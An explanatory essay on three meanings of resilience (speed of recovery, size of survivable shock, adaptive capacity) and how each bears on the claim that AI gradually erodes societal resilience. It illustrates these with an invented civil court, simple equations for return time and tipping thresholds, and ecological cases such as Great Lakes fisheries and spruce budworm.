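# Three meanings of resilience in the argument that AI erodes society

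## Resilience and the argument that AI erodes it

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) proposed that AI could lead to catastrophe without any single catastrophic machine. Under this accumulative hypothesis, many smaller harms from AI could build up over time, "weakening systemic resilience until a triggering event causes unrecoverable collapse". Once democratic institutions, markets and networks of social trust have become fragile enough, even a modest disturbance could bring them down together.

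The argument that AI erodes society requires resilience to decline, but researchers use "resilience" to describe different things. A society can lose resilience in three ways: its markets take longer to calm after a bad week, it still calms quickly but could no longer survive a bad year, or its officials forget how to change a failing rule. Each loss requires different evidence and a different remedy. The question of which kind of resilience is being lost also arises for gradual disempowerment, the claim by Kulveit and co-authors that humans could lose influence over society step by step as AI replaces their participation.

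### A court and its backlog

A regional civil court, with invented numbers, is enough to introduce the vocabulary.

A *system* is a set of connected parts with a boundary between it and its surroundings. For a court, the parts are the judges, clerks, lawyers and litigants, and the parliament that votes the court's budget lies outside. Someone who included the parliament would be studying a different system and might well reach a different answer.

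The *state* of a system is the current values of the variables that describe it. *Resilience, Adaptability and Transformability in Social–ecological Systems* (Walker, Holling and colleagues, 2004) describes a stretch of grazing land by its amounts of grass, shrubs and livestock. The number of undecided cases is enough to describe the court's state. In an ordinary month, it is about 10,000.

The court's backlog stays near 10,000 cases because of *feedback*, an effect that loops back on its own cause. When the backlog grows, waits lengthen, some parties settle privately, and the presiding judge pays for overtime, so the backlog shrinks again. When it drops well below 10,000, people whom the wait had deterred start to file, and it rises. A backlog of 10,000 is therefore an *equilibrium*, a state that the system's own feedbacks maintain or restore. A *disturbance* is anything that pushes the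 system away from its equilibrium. For example, if a flood shuts the courthouse for two months and 8,000 extra cases pile up, the backlog rises to 18,000, and the court works off the excess over the following year.

Feedback can also make things worse. Suppose the backlog passes 30,000 and waits run to several years. Debtors learn that no judgment will arrive in time to hurt them, so more of them break their contracts and more creditors sue. Overworked clerks resign, and overtime can no longer keep pace. Eventually people stop suing and deal only with relatives, or hire someone to collect the debt by other means. The backlog levels off at perhaps 60,000 in a court that few people use and no politician wants to fund. This is also an equilibrium, but a bad one. The 30,000 mark is a *threshold*. The states from which the backlog returns to 10,000 form a *basin of attraction*, and the threshold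 is its edge. Crossing it is a *regime shift*, because different feedbacks now determine the size of the backlog.

The flood is a shock to the court's state because it quickly changes the backlog itself. Suppose instead that over ten years the experienced judges retire and the ministry does not replace them, since new software handles the routine claims. The backlog stays at 10,000 and the annual reports look fine. But fewer people could deal with a surge of difficult cases, so the threshold falls from 30,000 to 16,000. When the next flood adds the same 8,000 cases as the last one, the backlog reaches 18,000 and passes the threshold. The number of experienced judges is a *slow variable*, a background condition that changes gradually and alters the size of the basin, or whether the basin exists.

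Walker and colleagues thus point out that a system can leave its basin either by crossing a threshold or because the threshold moves past it. If the retirements went on until the threshold fell below 10,000, the court would slide into the bad equilibrium without any flood. Carpenter, Walker and colleagues (2001), in *From Metaphor to Measurement*, warn that modelers find it convenient to hold slow variables fixed, but these "parameters that aren't" drift, and policy can alter them. An estimate of the court's resilience based on today's staffing could be badly wrong in five years.

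The accumulative hypothesis seems to need both kinds of change, a long weakening in the background followed by a shock. Kasirzadeh blurs the line between them a little by describing the weakening itself as a series of small disruptions.

### Three conceptions and three verdicts

*Engineering resilience* is how fast a system returns to its equilibrium after a small disturbance. *Ecological resilience* is how large a disturbance a system can absorb before it moves to a different stable state. The third meaning covers people's *adaptive capacity*, which is their ability to learn, adjust and keep the system away from a threshold, and their *transformative capacity*, which is their ability to build a different kind of system when they can no longer keep the present one.

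After ten years of retirements and software, the court's engineering resilience has risen. The software clears routine claims quickly, so when a burst pipe closes the building for a few days, the backlog returns to normal in two weeks instead of the two months it took at the start. But the court's ecological resilience has fallen by more than two thirds, because the surge it can take without tipping over has shrunk from 20,000 extra cases to 6,000. Adaptive and transformative capacity have not changed, because the regional judicial council, which can hire temporary judges, try out a new procedure or set up an arbitration tribunal, has the same members, powers and money as before.

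So has the software eroded the court's resilience? An honest inspector could answer no, yes or "no change", and support each answer with figures.

The figures are not equally easy to obtain, though. Small disturbances happen every month, so the court's ordinary records show how quickly it recovers from them. Those records don't show how large a surge the court could survive, because no surge in an ordinary year is large enough to test that. A society could therefore lose a good deal of ecological resilience while every routine statistic improved. This possibility makes the erosion argument worth taking seriously but also hard to check, since a decade could be calm whether or not the basin was shrinking.

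### How one word came to cover all this

The technical use of "resilience" began in ecology. Holling (1973), in *Resilience and Stability of Ecological Systems*, distinguished it from stability, though later writers partly undid the distinction. *Stability* was the ability to return to equilibrium after a temporary disturbance; the faster the return and the smaller the fluctuations, the more stable the system. *Resilience* was how much change a system could absorb while the relationships between its populations persisted. The difference came from two ways of looking at systems. An engineer who designs a device for a narrow range of predictable conditions wants constant performance, while someone who depends on a system that is often hit by unexpected events is more concerned with whether it will survive. Holling thought a system could have one property without the other, and used forests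 and fisheries as evidence.

In 1973, Holling called speed of return "stability" and distinguished it from resilience. Other ecologists used "resilience" differently. In 1984, Stuart Pimm measured it by how well a system resists disturbance and how fast it returns afterwards. Both definitions were established in the literature by the time *Engineering Resilience versus Ecological Resilience* (Holling, 1996) gave them the names still used today. Holling renamed his 1973 concept of resilience "ecological resilience" and used "engineering resilience" for what he had called stability.

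In the 1996 chapter, Holling also traces the disagreement to whether a system has more than one stable state. If it has only one, it eventually returns there after every disturbance, and we can measure only how far it was pushed and how long it takes to return. If it has two or more, it may recover quickly from every small disturbance and still be moved into a different state by a large one. Holling saw the same split appearing in economics, where increasing returns to scale can give a market several stable outcomes among competing technologies. The invented court has a second stable state by construction, but whether real courts, banks and parliaments have one is a question of fact. Anyone who claims that AI is pushing a real institution towards a threshold has to give some reason to think the threshold exists.

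Researchers extended the idea of resilience to societies around the turn of the century. Carpenter's group studied farming regions around North American lakes and sheep country in Australia, and treated the farmers and regulators as parts of the system along with the water and the grass. They counted the capacity to learn and adapt as a component of resilience. Three years later Walker and colleagues, a group that included Carpenter and Holling, treated that capacity as a separate attribute that acts on resilience from within the system, and added transformability as another attribute. They reasoned that a society as a whole has no intentions, but the people in it do, and they can try to move a threshold or keep away from it.

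By then the word was widely used. A review by Brand and Jax, reprinted in the anthology *Community Resilience to Climate Change*, sorted its uses into ten definitions. Some are purely descriptive, while others treat a resilient system as good by definition.

### Resilience of what, to what?

To keep the word "resilience" usable, Carpenter and colleagues proposed that anyone making a claim about it must specify resilience "of what" and "to what". The claim should also include a time period and a scale. Practitioners had been asking them how to measure resilience in particular places, and the researchers found that nobody could begin without first specifying which state of the system and which disturbances they meant.

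For the lakes, the "what" is the clear-water state, and the "to what" is a short-term pulse of phosphorus, a nutrient that feeds algae, caused by weather or human activity. A claim of resilience that doesn't name the state is useless, because a lake full of algae can also be resilient, and its managers would like it to be less so. Carpenter and colleagues make the same point about societies, noting that dictatorships can be highly resilient.

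Time matters because a gain in resilience now can lead to a loss later. Iron axes probably helped early farming societies persist by letting them clear more forest and grow more food. But once the forest had shrunk past a certain point, leaving fields fallow no longer restored the soil. Scale matters for a similar reason. A region can survive a drought because the state sends supplies, but if enough regions come to depend on such help, the state may become less resilient.

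"Societal resilience", a phrase now common in AI policy, does badly under this rule. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio and colleagues, defines it by four abilities: when a shock or harm comes, a resilient society can resist it, absorb it, recover from it and adapt to it. Recovering is close to engineering resilience, absorbing is ecological resilience, and adapting is adaptive capacity. Resisting is a further property, which Carpenter's group call resistance, meaning how little a given force moves the system. For example, a courthouse on higher ground might gain 3,000 cases from the flood instead of 8,000. It is sensible for a government to want all four, but they don't form a single quantity that AI might be reducing, because one can rise while another falls.

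*Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) proposes indicators for measuring a whole country's resilience to AI. It keeps separate lists for cyberattacks and for chemical and biological attacks, which makes clear what the country should be resilient to. Specifying what should be resilient is harder. When the researchers tried the framework on Australia, they found it hard to say whether the country's resilience was adequate, because they had neither a defined ideal state nor comparable scores for other countries. Their category of "coping capacity" also covers both absorbing a shock and recovering from it, so it combines the size of the shock with the speed of return. The paper acknowledges a tension between coping, which preserves a system's existing structure, and adaptation or transformation, which may require people to change it.

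In *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience*, Simons, Saeri and colleagues (2026) adapted that framework to companies that deploy AI agents, systems that plan and use tools to carry out tasks. They call societal resilience "a relational concept" because it is always resilience to a particular threat, and they warn that the term could become an empty buzzword. They also record a political objection that talk of resilience can make a technology's harms sound inevitable and leave the people harmed to adjust. Carpenter's rule partly addresses this objection, since a writer who has to specify "to what" must at least mention where the shock comes from.

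The missing "of what" is the more serious gap in the erosion argument. If a government uses AI surveillance to spot protests before they grow, its hold on power may become more resilient to unrest, while competitive elections in the same country become less resilient to a disputed count. We can't say whether societal resilience has gone up or down until someone specifies which arrangement they mean. Kasirzadeh names institutions, markets and social trust, and offers a scenario triggered by a cyberattack on power grids across three continents, but the hypothesis itself doesn't specify a trigger. A version that followed the rule would be much narrower. An example is the claim that over the next ten years the use of AI will reduce the largest surge of cases from which a particular country's civil courts can recover. That claim could be false, and one can at least imagine testing it against staffing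 records and past surges.

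## Resilience as the speed of return after a shock

Speed of return is the easiest kind of resilience to quantify. It can be calculated with a short derivation that works for anything with a stable equilibrium, whether a court, a fish stock or a share index.

### From a rule of change to a return time

Let x be the state of the system, for example the court's backlog, and suppose that the rate at which x changes depends only on its current value:

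dx/dt = f(x)

When the court's backlog is x, f(x) is the number of cases that arrive each month minus the number that leave. At the equilibrium, x*, the two numbers are equal, so f(x*) = 0.

Now suppose a small disturbance moves the backlog away from equilibrium by u = x − x*. Any smooth curve looks almost straight close up, so near x* the value of f is roughly its slope at x* times the distance u. Mathematicians call this step linearisation. The slope, f'(x*), is negative here, because a backlog above normal shrinks and one below normal grows. If k stands for −f'(x*), which makes it a positive number, then

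du/dt = −ku, and therefore u(t) = u(0)e^(−kt)

The deviation shrinks by the same fraction in every equal interval of time. The constant k is the return rate, and 1/k is the return time. About 37% of the deviation is left after one return time, and 5% after three. An exponential curve never reaches zero, so dating "recovery" requires choosing a cut-off.

Suppose the court's backlog falls at a rate of 750 cases a month when it is 500 cases above normal. The slope is −750/500, so k is 1.5 per month and the return time is about 20 days. If a burst pipe adds 500 cases, about 112 of them remain after one month and 25, or 5%, after two. If 5% counts as back to normal, this matches the two months the court took to recover before it bought the software. Afterwards it took two weeks, so by the same cut-off k rose to about 6.4 per month and the return time fell to less than five days.

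A society has many variables. *Resilience, reactivity and variability* (Arnoldi, Loreau and Haegeman, 2015) covers this general case, replacing the single slope with a matrix that records how each variable affects the others. The system then has several modes, combinations of variables that each shrink at their own rate, given by the matrix's eigenvalues. The fast modes die away first, so the slowest one determines the long-run speed of return.

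Their example is a pair of species that help each other unequally. One mode shrinks at a rate of 1.5 and the other at 0.5, so the return rate of the whole system is 0.5 and the return time is two time units. But if a shock reduces the second species by one unit and leaves the first unchanged, the first then falls by as much as 0.96 units before both recover. One part of a system can therefore suffer its worst damage well after a shock that hit a different part.

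A quick recovery in one part of a society is weak evidence that the whole society recovers quickly. If share prices recover from a banking scandal in weeks but trust in banks takes ten years, the society's return time is ten years.

### How far it falls and how fast it comes back

Ecologists were already using "resilience" to mean speed of return in the 1970s, and Pimm included that meaning in his 1984 review of ecological stability. *Navigating the complexity of ecological stability* (Donohue, Hillebrand and colleagues, 2016), which Pimm co-wrote, lists the five components he distinguished. Resilience is the rate of return. *Resistance* is how far a shock moves the system, measured by comparing a variable before and after the disturbance. The other three are whether the system returns at all, how much it varies, and how long it stays in the same state. Holling's engineering resilience covers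 both resistance and speed of return, but a system can do well on one and badly on the other.

Share prices show the difference between how far a system falls and how fast it recovers. *Measuring resilience is essential to understand it*, by Pimm, Donohue and colleagues, reports that the Dow Jones index of American shares fell 14% after the terrorist attacks of 2001 and 23% in the crash of 1987. The index took seven trading days to regain half of the first loss and 85 to regain half of the second. The half-life of a deviation is about 0.69/k, so the return times, 1/k, were roughly 10 and 123 days. The 1987 fall was less than twice as deep, but the recovery took about twelve times as long. The paper uses half-lives because the time to a full recovery depends on the depth of the fall as well as the speed of return.

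They also argue that "resilience" should keep this meaning because the word has meant rebounding since the seventeenth century and because return times have units that researchers can compare. They think thresholds are hard or impossible to locate in advance, and that talk of them often borders on ideology. This is a fair challenge to anyone who says AI is pushing society towards a threshold. But ecologists seldom measure the rate of return. Donohue and colleagues found 354 papers in leading journals that measured ecological stability, and only about 7% of them looked at resilience in Pimm's sense.

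Speed of return suits other fields better than it suits ecology. Holling thought engineers favoured it because staying near one equilibrium keeps the mathematics tractable and lets them look for an optimal design. If a device has other operating states, they add safeguards to keep it out of them. He saw the same near-equilibrium view as one of the foundations of economic theory. He also suspected that people chose between the two kinds of resilience more from loyalty to a discipline than from evidence about nature. The engineers' assumption is reasonable for a bridge because they can design it to have one acceptable state, but nobody designed a society that way.

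### Recovery curves

Researchers who apply the idea to cities and infrastructure usually plot how much of some function remains over time, such as the share of trains running. The curve drops at the shock and climbs back. The depth of the drop shows how much of the shock the system absorbed, and the slope of the climb shows how fast it recovered. According to *Do we practice what we preach?* (2024), a review of how researchers measure resilience, such curves are the most popular approach in infrastructure protection.

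The area between the curve and the normal level combines the depth of the drop with the speed of recovery. In *Causal resilience curves* (2023), a study of disruptions on a metro, this area represents the total loss of service to travellers. If function drops by d and recovers exponentially at rate k, the area is d/k. A 20% loss with a return time (1/k) of five days therefore causes the same total loss as a 2% loss with a return time of fifty days, equivalent to one full day without service. A city that reports only the area can't tell whether it needs stronger tunnels or faster repair crews.

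Real recoveries sometimes follow the formula closely. *Universality of population recovery patterns after disasters* (2019) tracked how many people were away from home after Hurricanes Maria and Irma and three disasters in Japan, including the Tohoku tsunami. In all five cases, the displaced share of the population fell approximately exponentially. But the fitted curve has an extra term for long-term displacement, because the displaced share may not fall to zero.

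### What repeated shocks do

So far each shock has had time to fade. Suppose instead that a software fault hits the court every month and adds 1,000 cases, or 10% of its normal backlog. Let d be the size of each shock as a fraction of the normal backlog and T the number of months between shocks, so d = 0.1 and T = 1.

Just after the first shock, the deviation is d. By the time the next one arrives, it has shrunk to de^(−kT), and the new shock adds another d. Just after the third shock, the deviation is d + de^(−kT) + de^(−2kT), and so on. Each term is the same fraction of the one before it, so the sum doesn't grow forever. It settles at

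d / (1 − e^(−kT))

The result depends heavily on k:

| Number of shocks so far | Deviation if k = 1 | Deviation if k = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.19 |
| 5 | 0.16 | 0.41 |
| 10 | 0.16 | 0.66 |
| 30 | 0.16 | 1.00 |
| Final level | 0.16 | 1.05 |

With fast recovery, the court carries about 1,600 extra cases after each fault and clears most of them before the next. With slow recovery, it ends up with about 10,500 extra cases, and 9,500 of them remain when the next fault occurs. Its backlog has roughly doubled, although no fault was worse than the first and the derivation includes no threshold.

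Pharmacologists use the same arithmetic for drug doses. *Upholding or Breaking the Law of Superposition in Pharmacokinetics* (Yousef, Yáñez and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an invented drug with a half-life of four hours. Each dose raises the concentration in the blood by 20 milligrams per litre. If a patient takes it every eight hours, a quarter of each dose remains when the next is taken, and the peaks rise from 20 to 25 to 26.25 before levelling off at about 26.7. If the patient takes it every four hours, the peaks level off at twice the peak of a single dose. Reaching the plateau takes about five half-lives, so the time depends on how fast the body clears the drug, not on the size of the dose.

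This is the simplest model of the weakening Kasirzadeh describes, in which many small disruptions add up. When recovery is slow compared with the gap between shocks, the final level is close to d/(kT). Halving the speed of recovery then does as much damage as doubling the size or frequency of the shocks. AI could therefore make a society worse off by slowing its recovery from ordinary shocks, even if it caused no additional ones.

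The formula doesn't support the rest of the accumulative hypothesis, though, because under it the damage levels off and is reversible. If the software faults stop, the court returns to its old backlog, although with k = 0.1 it takes 30 months to lose 95% of the excess. Unrecoverable collapse requires something that the linear model leaves out. In principle the two cases look different in the data, because the monthly increases shrink by about 10% each month in the linear model with k = 0.1 but grow in a runaway process.

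The calculation also assumes that k stays the same however many shocks arrive. Yousef and colleagues point to phenytoin, a drug whose clearance from the body can saturate, so that repeated doses no longer simply add up. A court with a fixed overtime budget can saturate in the same way. People can also get better at recovering when shocks are frequent, as Riris, Silva and colleagues found in *Frequent disturbances enhanced the resilience of past human populations* (2024). So it is unclear whether a steady run of AI incidents would weaken or strengthen a society's capacity for repair.

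### Large shocks and moving equilibria

Linearisation is reliable only close to the equilibrium. With k = 1.5 per month, the formula predicts that the 8,000 extra cases from the flood will shrink to 400 in two months. The backlog would have to fall at an initial rate of 12,000 cases a month, which the court could not achieve with any amount of overtime. The court needed a year.

Meyer, Hoyer-Leitzel and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying resilience to recurrent ecosystem disturbances using flow-kick dynamics*, show that two systems with the same return rate near equilibrium can differ in which shocks they survive. They model two fisheries with the same equilibrium of 100 kilotonnes, the same return rate near it and the same threshold of 20 kilotonnes, below which the stock dies out. One stock grows faster at every level between the threshold and the equilibrium, so it survives harvests that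 destroy the other. Even the stronger stock's survival depends on the size and timing of the harvests. It settles into a steady cycle if fishers take 12 kilotonnes every three months, but collapses if they take 40 every ten months, which is the same amount per year. The linear formula would predict a plateau in both cases.

It could not predict anything else, because it allows only one equilibrium. Ludwig, Walker and Holling (1997), in *Sustainability, Stability, and Resilience*, remark that such a system "cannot fail us or surprise us", and object that most economic theory rests on similar assumptions. They also point out that recovery may be slow either because the pull towards equilibrium is weak or because the shock has carried the system close to the edge of its basin, where movement is slow even if the pull near the equilibrium is strong.

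A system with a high return rate can also have a bad equilibrium. Suppose budget cuts raise the court's normal backlog from 10,000 cases to 14,000. After a burst pipe, the backlog returns to 14,000 within two weeks, so k is as high as before. But if the court still decides the same number of cases a month, people wait 40% longer for a judgment. Some researchers measure this change separately. *Quantifying Community Resilience Based on Fluctuations in Visits to Point-of-Interest* (2020), which tracks recovery through visits to different kinds of places, compares the steady level after a disruption with the level before it.

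That comparison needs a clear baseline, and long records often lack one. Pimm and colleagues concede that neither share prices nor British woodcock harvests show an obvious equilibrium, only small changes on top of larger and slower ones. They list the recovery time of Ireland's population, which fell after potato blight struck in the 1840s, as "not yet". The population may have a very long return time, or the famine may have moved the equilibrium, in which case recovery could have finished long ago at a lower level.

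## Resilience as the size of shock a system can absorb

Fish populations in the Great Lakes of North America also fell and stayed low, as Ireland's population did. Commercial crews fished the lakes intensively for sturgeon, herring and whitefish before 1930. According to Holling, catches in each fishery stayed high for a long time and then dropped steeply, and the fish didn't come back when fishing eased. Sturgeon grow slowly and mature late, so a long return time could explain why they didn't recover, but it doesn't explain the herring and whitefish so well. Pollution may have kept stocks low later, but the herring collapsed in the early 1920s, before the pollution was at its worst.

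Holling's explanation was that fishing had pushed the herring from a basin of attraction with a high equilibrium into one with a low equilibrium. If so, the useful question is how large a loss the stock could have taken before it left the first basin. It makes no sense to ask how long the herring will take to return, because nothing is pulling them back to the high equilibrium.

### A steady fishery and an unsteady forest

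In Lake Michigan, the annual catch of lake trout stayed around six million pounds from 1898 to 1940. It then rose for four years, and by the 1950s the trout had almost disappeared. The likely trigger was the sea lamprey, a foreign predator that spread through the lakes after engineers built the Welland Canal. There were still very few lampreys when the trout collapsed, but fishing crews were probably already taking as many trout as the stock could replace, so a small extra loss was enough. Holling thought that if the lamprey hadn't caused the collapse, a change in the weather or a new competitor would have.

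The trout's decline is close to the pattern Kasirzadeh describes, in which a modest trigger follows decades of hidden weakening. But it is weaker evidence for a second stable state, because the new predator also changed conditions in the lake. The trout may have stayed scarce simply because the lake had become worse for them.

Holling's contrasting case is the spruce budworm, an insect that attacks conifers in eastern Canada and had six outbreaks there between the early 1700s and the time he wrote. Between outbreaks, natural enemies keep the budworm very rare, and balsam fir gradually crowds out the spruce and birch. Once the fir is mature, a run of unusually dry years lets the budworm multiply faster than its enemies can eat it. It kills most of the mature fir, and its population then collapses for lack of trees. Young fir grows back among the surviving spruce and birch. Without the outbreaks,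 the fir would eventually drive the other trees out.

In Holling's terms, the fishery was stable but not resilient. The forest's species persisted through wide swings in their numbers, and he thought this instability made the forest resilient. Thirty years of records on Canadian forest insects were consistent with this view. Insect populations in harsh climates fluctuated widely but survived extreme weather, while those in mild climates were steadier and coped less well with extremes.

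Whether the budworm forest counts as a success depends on what is supposed to be resilient. The mixture of species persists, but a company that sells fir loses its stock every few decades.

Holling admitted that his examples were a biased sample. Few systems had good long-term records, and some badly disturbed ones had recovered completely, mostly where species could move back in from outside. Similarly, a country can usually borrow money, judges or ideas from its neighbours. It would have less to borrow if the same shock hit them all at once.

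### A model with two stable states

The simplest way to see how a basin works is to write down an equation that has two of them. Let x be how well an institution functions, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (fully), and suppose that

dx/dt = r x (x − a)(1 − x)

The parameter r sets the pace of change, and a is a number between 0 and 1. If x is between a and 1, all three factors are positive, so x rises to 1. If x is between 0 and a, the factor (x − a) is negative, so x falls to 0. The two stable states are therefore 0 and 1. The rate of change is also zero at x = a, but any small push moves x further away, so a is the threshold. The basin of the good state, x = 1, extends 1 − a below it.

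*Resilience of dynamical systems* (Krakovská, Kuehn and Longo, 2021) uses the same equation, with r scaled differently, to model an animal population that dies out below a minimum size. An institution might behave similarly if people use and fund it only when it works. The numbers below are only an illustration.

In an example with r = 1 and time measured in years, a shock reduces x from 1 to 0.7. If a = 0.2, the rate of change of x just after the shock is 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.105 per year, and the institution starts to recover. If a = 0.8, the rate is 0.7 × (−0.1) × 0.3 = −0.021 per year, and the institution keeps declining.

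| Years after the shock | x if a = 0.2 | x if a = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 0.94 | 0.60 |
| 6 | 0.99 | 0.39 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.05 |

In both cases, x was 1 before the shock and the shock was identical. Only the threshold differed, and nobody could have inferred it from the institution's record. The collapse also starts slowly. After a year, the failing institution has lost only another 0.02, which an observer could easily mistake for a slow recovery.

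### Two routes out of a basin

Like the court, the institution in the model can leave its basin because of a large shock or because a slow variable moves the threshold *a*. If *a* rises slowly from 0.2 to 0.8, the smallest shock that causes collapse shrinks from 0.8 to 0.2. When *a* reaches 1, the threshold meets the good state, and any dip causes collapse.

Mathematicians call a change in the number or stability of a system's equilibria a bifurcation. In *Towards a unified framework for multiple stable states in ecological systems*, Paige, Patterson and Hastings (2026) distinguish noise-induced tipping, where random disturbances push the system out of its basin, from bifurcation-induced tipping, where changing conditions destroy the basin.

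Krakovská and colleagues also describe *rate-induced tipping*, which depends on how fast conditions change. As conditions change, the good equilibrium can move. The system keeps up if the equilibrium moves slowly, but if it moves quickly, the system falls behind and the threshold can overtake it, even though a good equilibrium existed at every moment. The critical speed can be hard or impossible to estimate. Someone who worries mainly about how fast AI is spreading may have rate-induced tipping in mind, and would need to show that institutions are falling behind, which the total harm done so far wouldn't establish.

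### Why putting things back may not work

A system shows *hysteresis* when it does not return to its earlier state after the conditions that changed it are restored. Scheffer and Carpenter (2003) warn that a large shift in an ecosystem with alternative stable states may be difficult to reverse. In the model, x = 0 remains stable for every positive value of a, so better conditions alone never revive an institution that has collapsed completely.

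The timing of a repair makes a large difference. Suppose that in year six a government rehires the declining institution's staff, as described in the table, and brings a back down to 0.2. By then x is 0.39, which is above the new threshold, so the institution recovers on its own. If the government waits until year ten, x is 0.05 and the same repair is not enough for the institution to recover. Rehiring is enough only before x falls to 0.2, which happens shortly before year eight. After that, someone must also raise x directly, for instance with emergency funding, until it passes 0.2 and the institution's own feedbacks can raise it further.

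A collapse with hysteresis is therefore harder to undo than to cause, but it may still be reversible. Kasirzadeh's "unrecoverable" is a stronger claim. It requires that nobody can restore the conditions and provide the extra push, perhaps because the institutions that would have to do it have collapsed too.

Many systems recover once conditions improve far enough, but the point of return differs from the point of collapse. Rocha, Schill and colleagues (2025), in *Regime shifts and transformations in social-ecological systems*, report that tropical forest gives way to savanna when rainfall drops to about 1,500 millimetres a year, but savanna turns back into forest only when it rises to about 2,000. Between the two figures, either can persist. The usual explanation is fire. Regular grass fires kill young trees and keep the savanna open, whereas a closed canopy suppresses the grass and stops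 fires from spreading.

Shallow lakes have a similar pair of feedbacks. Water plants hold down the sediment and suppress algae, which keeps the water clear enough for the plants. Once algae take over, they shade out the plants, and the water stays murky. Paige and colleagues point out that restoring a clear lake may therefore require weakening the feedbacks that keep it murky as well as reducing the pollution.

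### Width, depth and distance from the edge

Ecologists often picture a basin as a valley in a landscape, with the state of the system as a ball inside it. Walker and colleagues use this picture to divide ecological resilience into several components. *Latitude* is the most a system can change before it loses the ability to recover, or roughly the width of the valley. *Resistance* is how hard the system is to change, which depends on how deep and steep the valley is. *Precariousness* is how close the current state is to the threshold. (They add a component for influences from larger and smaller scales.)

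In the model, latitude below the good state is 1 − a, and precariousness depends on the distance x − a. An institution at x = 0.85 with a threshold of a = 0.8 is precarious because it is only 0.05 above the threshold.

Resistance requires one more step. Krakovská and colleagues measure it by the height of the ridge above the valley floor, which equals the area under the curve of dx/dt between a and 1. For this model, the height comes to

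r(1 − a)³(1 + a)/12

With r = 1, the height of the ridge is 0.0512 when a = 0.2 and 0.0012 when a = 0.8. The valley has become four times narrower but about 43 times shallower. Width is the better guide to whether the institution survives one sudden shock, since the shock moves the ball sideways regardless of the slope. The height of the ridge matters more if the institution suffers constant small random knocks, because each has to push the ball further uphill. A loss of latitude that looks moderate could therefore come with a much larger loss of protection against these small knocks.

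Walker and colleagues give the human body as an example of a system that is precarious but highly resistant. Its best temperature is very close to one that would kill it, but strong feedbacks keep it from reaching that point. Natural selection took about a hundred million years to develop those feedbacks. Managed fisheries and modern farming regions have no such history, and the researchers think these systems are much more likely to cross a threshold. The same could be true of an institution that has just rebuilt its procedures around new software, since no crisis has yet tested its safeguards.

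### The chance of surviving a random shock

*Basin stability* is the probability that a system returns to its good state after a random shock, which may be large. Calculating it involves assigning a probability to each possible shock, because nobody knows in advance which one will come.

If a shock is equally likely to leave the institution anywhere between 0 and 1, its basin stability is 1 − a, which gives 0.8 for the strong institution and 0.2 for the weak one. If shocks never exceed 0.4 and every size up to that is equally likely, the figures are 1 and 0.5. The weak institution's figure is higher only because the shocks are milder. A basin stability figure therefore means little without the assumed distribution of shocks, just as a claim of resilience means little without Carpenter's "to what".

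The probability also refers to a single shock. If an institution with a basin stability of 0.8 suffers five independent shocks, with time to recover fully between them, its probability of surviving all five is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. If the next shock comes before it has recovered, the odds are worse.

Researchers can't draw the basin for a system with many variables, but they can estimate basin stability by simulation. They start a model from several hundred random states and calculate the share of runs that end in the good state. With 500 runs, the standard error is at most about two percentage points. This estimate describes the model's behavior and is no better than the model's equations.

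An average over random shocks can also hide a weak spot. Halekotte and Feudel (2020), in *Minimal fatal shocks in multistable complex networks*, warn that a large basin may still have an edge very close to the good state in one direction. They searched for the smallest shock that would push a system out of its basin. Their algorithm starts with a fatal shock, then repeatedly changes its direction and reduces its size until it finds no smaller fatal shock.

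They applied it to models of 59 networks of plants and pollinators and of the British power grid. In a network from Morant Point in Jamaica, the smallest fatal shock fell mainly on a small branch of species connected to the rest by a single link. Ten species eventually died out. The shock also made many of the other species slightly more abundant, which increased the competition facing the branch. Such branches were the most vulnerable parts of both kinds of network.

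A random shock would rarely hit exactly that combination of species, but an attacker who understood the network could target it. The smallest fatal shock is therefore a more relevant measure than basin stability for Kasirzadeh's scenario of a cyberattack on power grids. Basin stability, which is an average, may be good enough for floods or epidemics.

### Does a society have two stable states?

All these terms have exact meanings in a system of equations, but Rocha and colleagues note that later writers sometimes use them as metaphors. "Threshold" and "tipping point" mean different things in mathematics, though many people treat them as synonyms. In the institution model, the threshold is the state x = a, and the tipping point is the condition a = 1, at which the good state loses its stability. "Society is near a tipping point" could therefore mean either that society is functioning badly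 or that it is functioning well but changing conditions are about to make that impossible.

Resilience in this sense is also hard to measure in a society. Fish can be counted and rainfall measured in millimetres, but trust in courts has no natural unit. Suppose one researcher scores an institution as x and another as x². Both scales run from 0 to 1 and rank every situation in the same order. But a threshold at 0.8 on the first scale is at 0.64 on the second, so the largest survivable fall from a score of 1 is 0.2 for one researcher and 0.36 for the other. Krakovská and colleagues show that latitude and distance to the threshold keep their values only if a change of scale preserves distances. The distance to a threshold therefore depends on the scale, although the existence of the threshold does not.

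Two kinds of evidence would show that a society, or part of it, has two stable states. The first is that it doesn't return to its earlier state when the earlier conditions are restored. In the invented court from earlier, the backlog would stay at 60,000 cases even after the ministry replaced all the judges who had retired. The second is that outcomes differ under the same conditions. Two regions might have the same laws, incomes, court budgets and staff, but one court works and the other is useless because a flood once hit only the second region.

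Each kind of evidence has a rival explanation. A court that hasn't returned to its earlier state may be recovering very slowly, or some other condition may have changed in the meantime, as happened to the trout when the lamprey arrived. Two regions that look alike may differ in something nobody measured. Paige and colleagues describe the same disputes in ecology. Satellite images show that in regions with intermediate rainfall, tree cover tends to be either high or low. Some researchers take this as evidence of two stable states, while critics attribute it to differences in the local environment. In 1974 the ecologist John Sutherland called multiple stable points "an undeniable reality" based on experiments with marine communities, but he then could not replicate the results.

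Christophe Soulé proved in 2003 that, for a broad class of equations, a system can have two stable states only if it contains a positive feedback loop, or vicious circle, which amplifies a disturbance. But the loop doesn't guarantee a second stable state, as Paige and colleagues illustrate with a model of two competing species. Each suppresses the other, so a loss for one helps its rival, which then suppresses it further. If each species harms its rival twice as much as it harms its own kind, the model can have two stable states, with a different species dominant in each. If each harms its rival half as much as its own kind, the loop is still present but weaker, and the model has only one stable state, in which both species coexist.

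Arguments about AI and society often describe a vicious circle and then conclude that a collapse would be permanent. For example, if people who distrust the news stop paying for it, the news may get worse and lose more readers. Depending on how strong each effect is, the result could be a second stable state or a deeper slump from which the news eventually recovers. Anyone who claims there is a second stable state has to estimate how strong those effects are.

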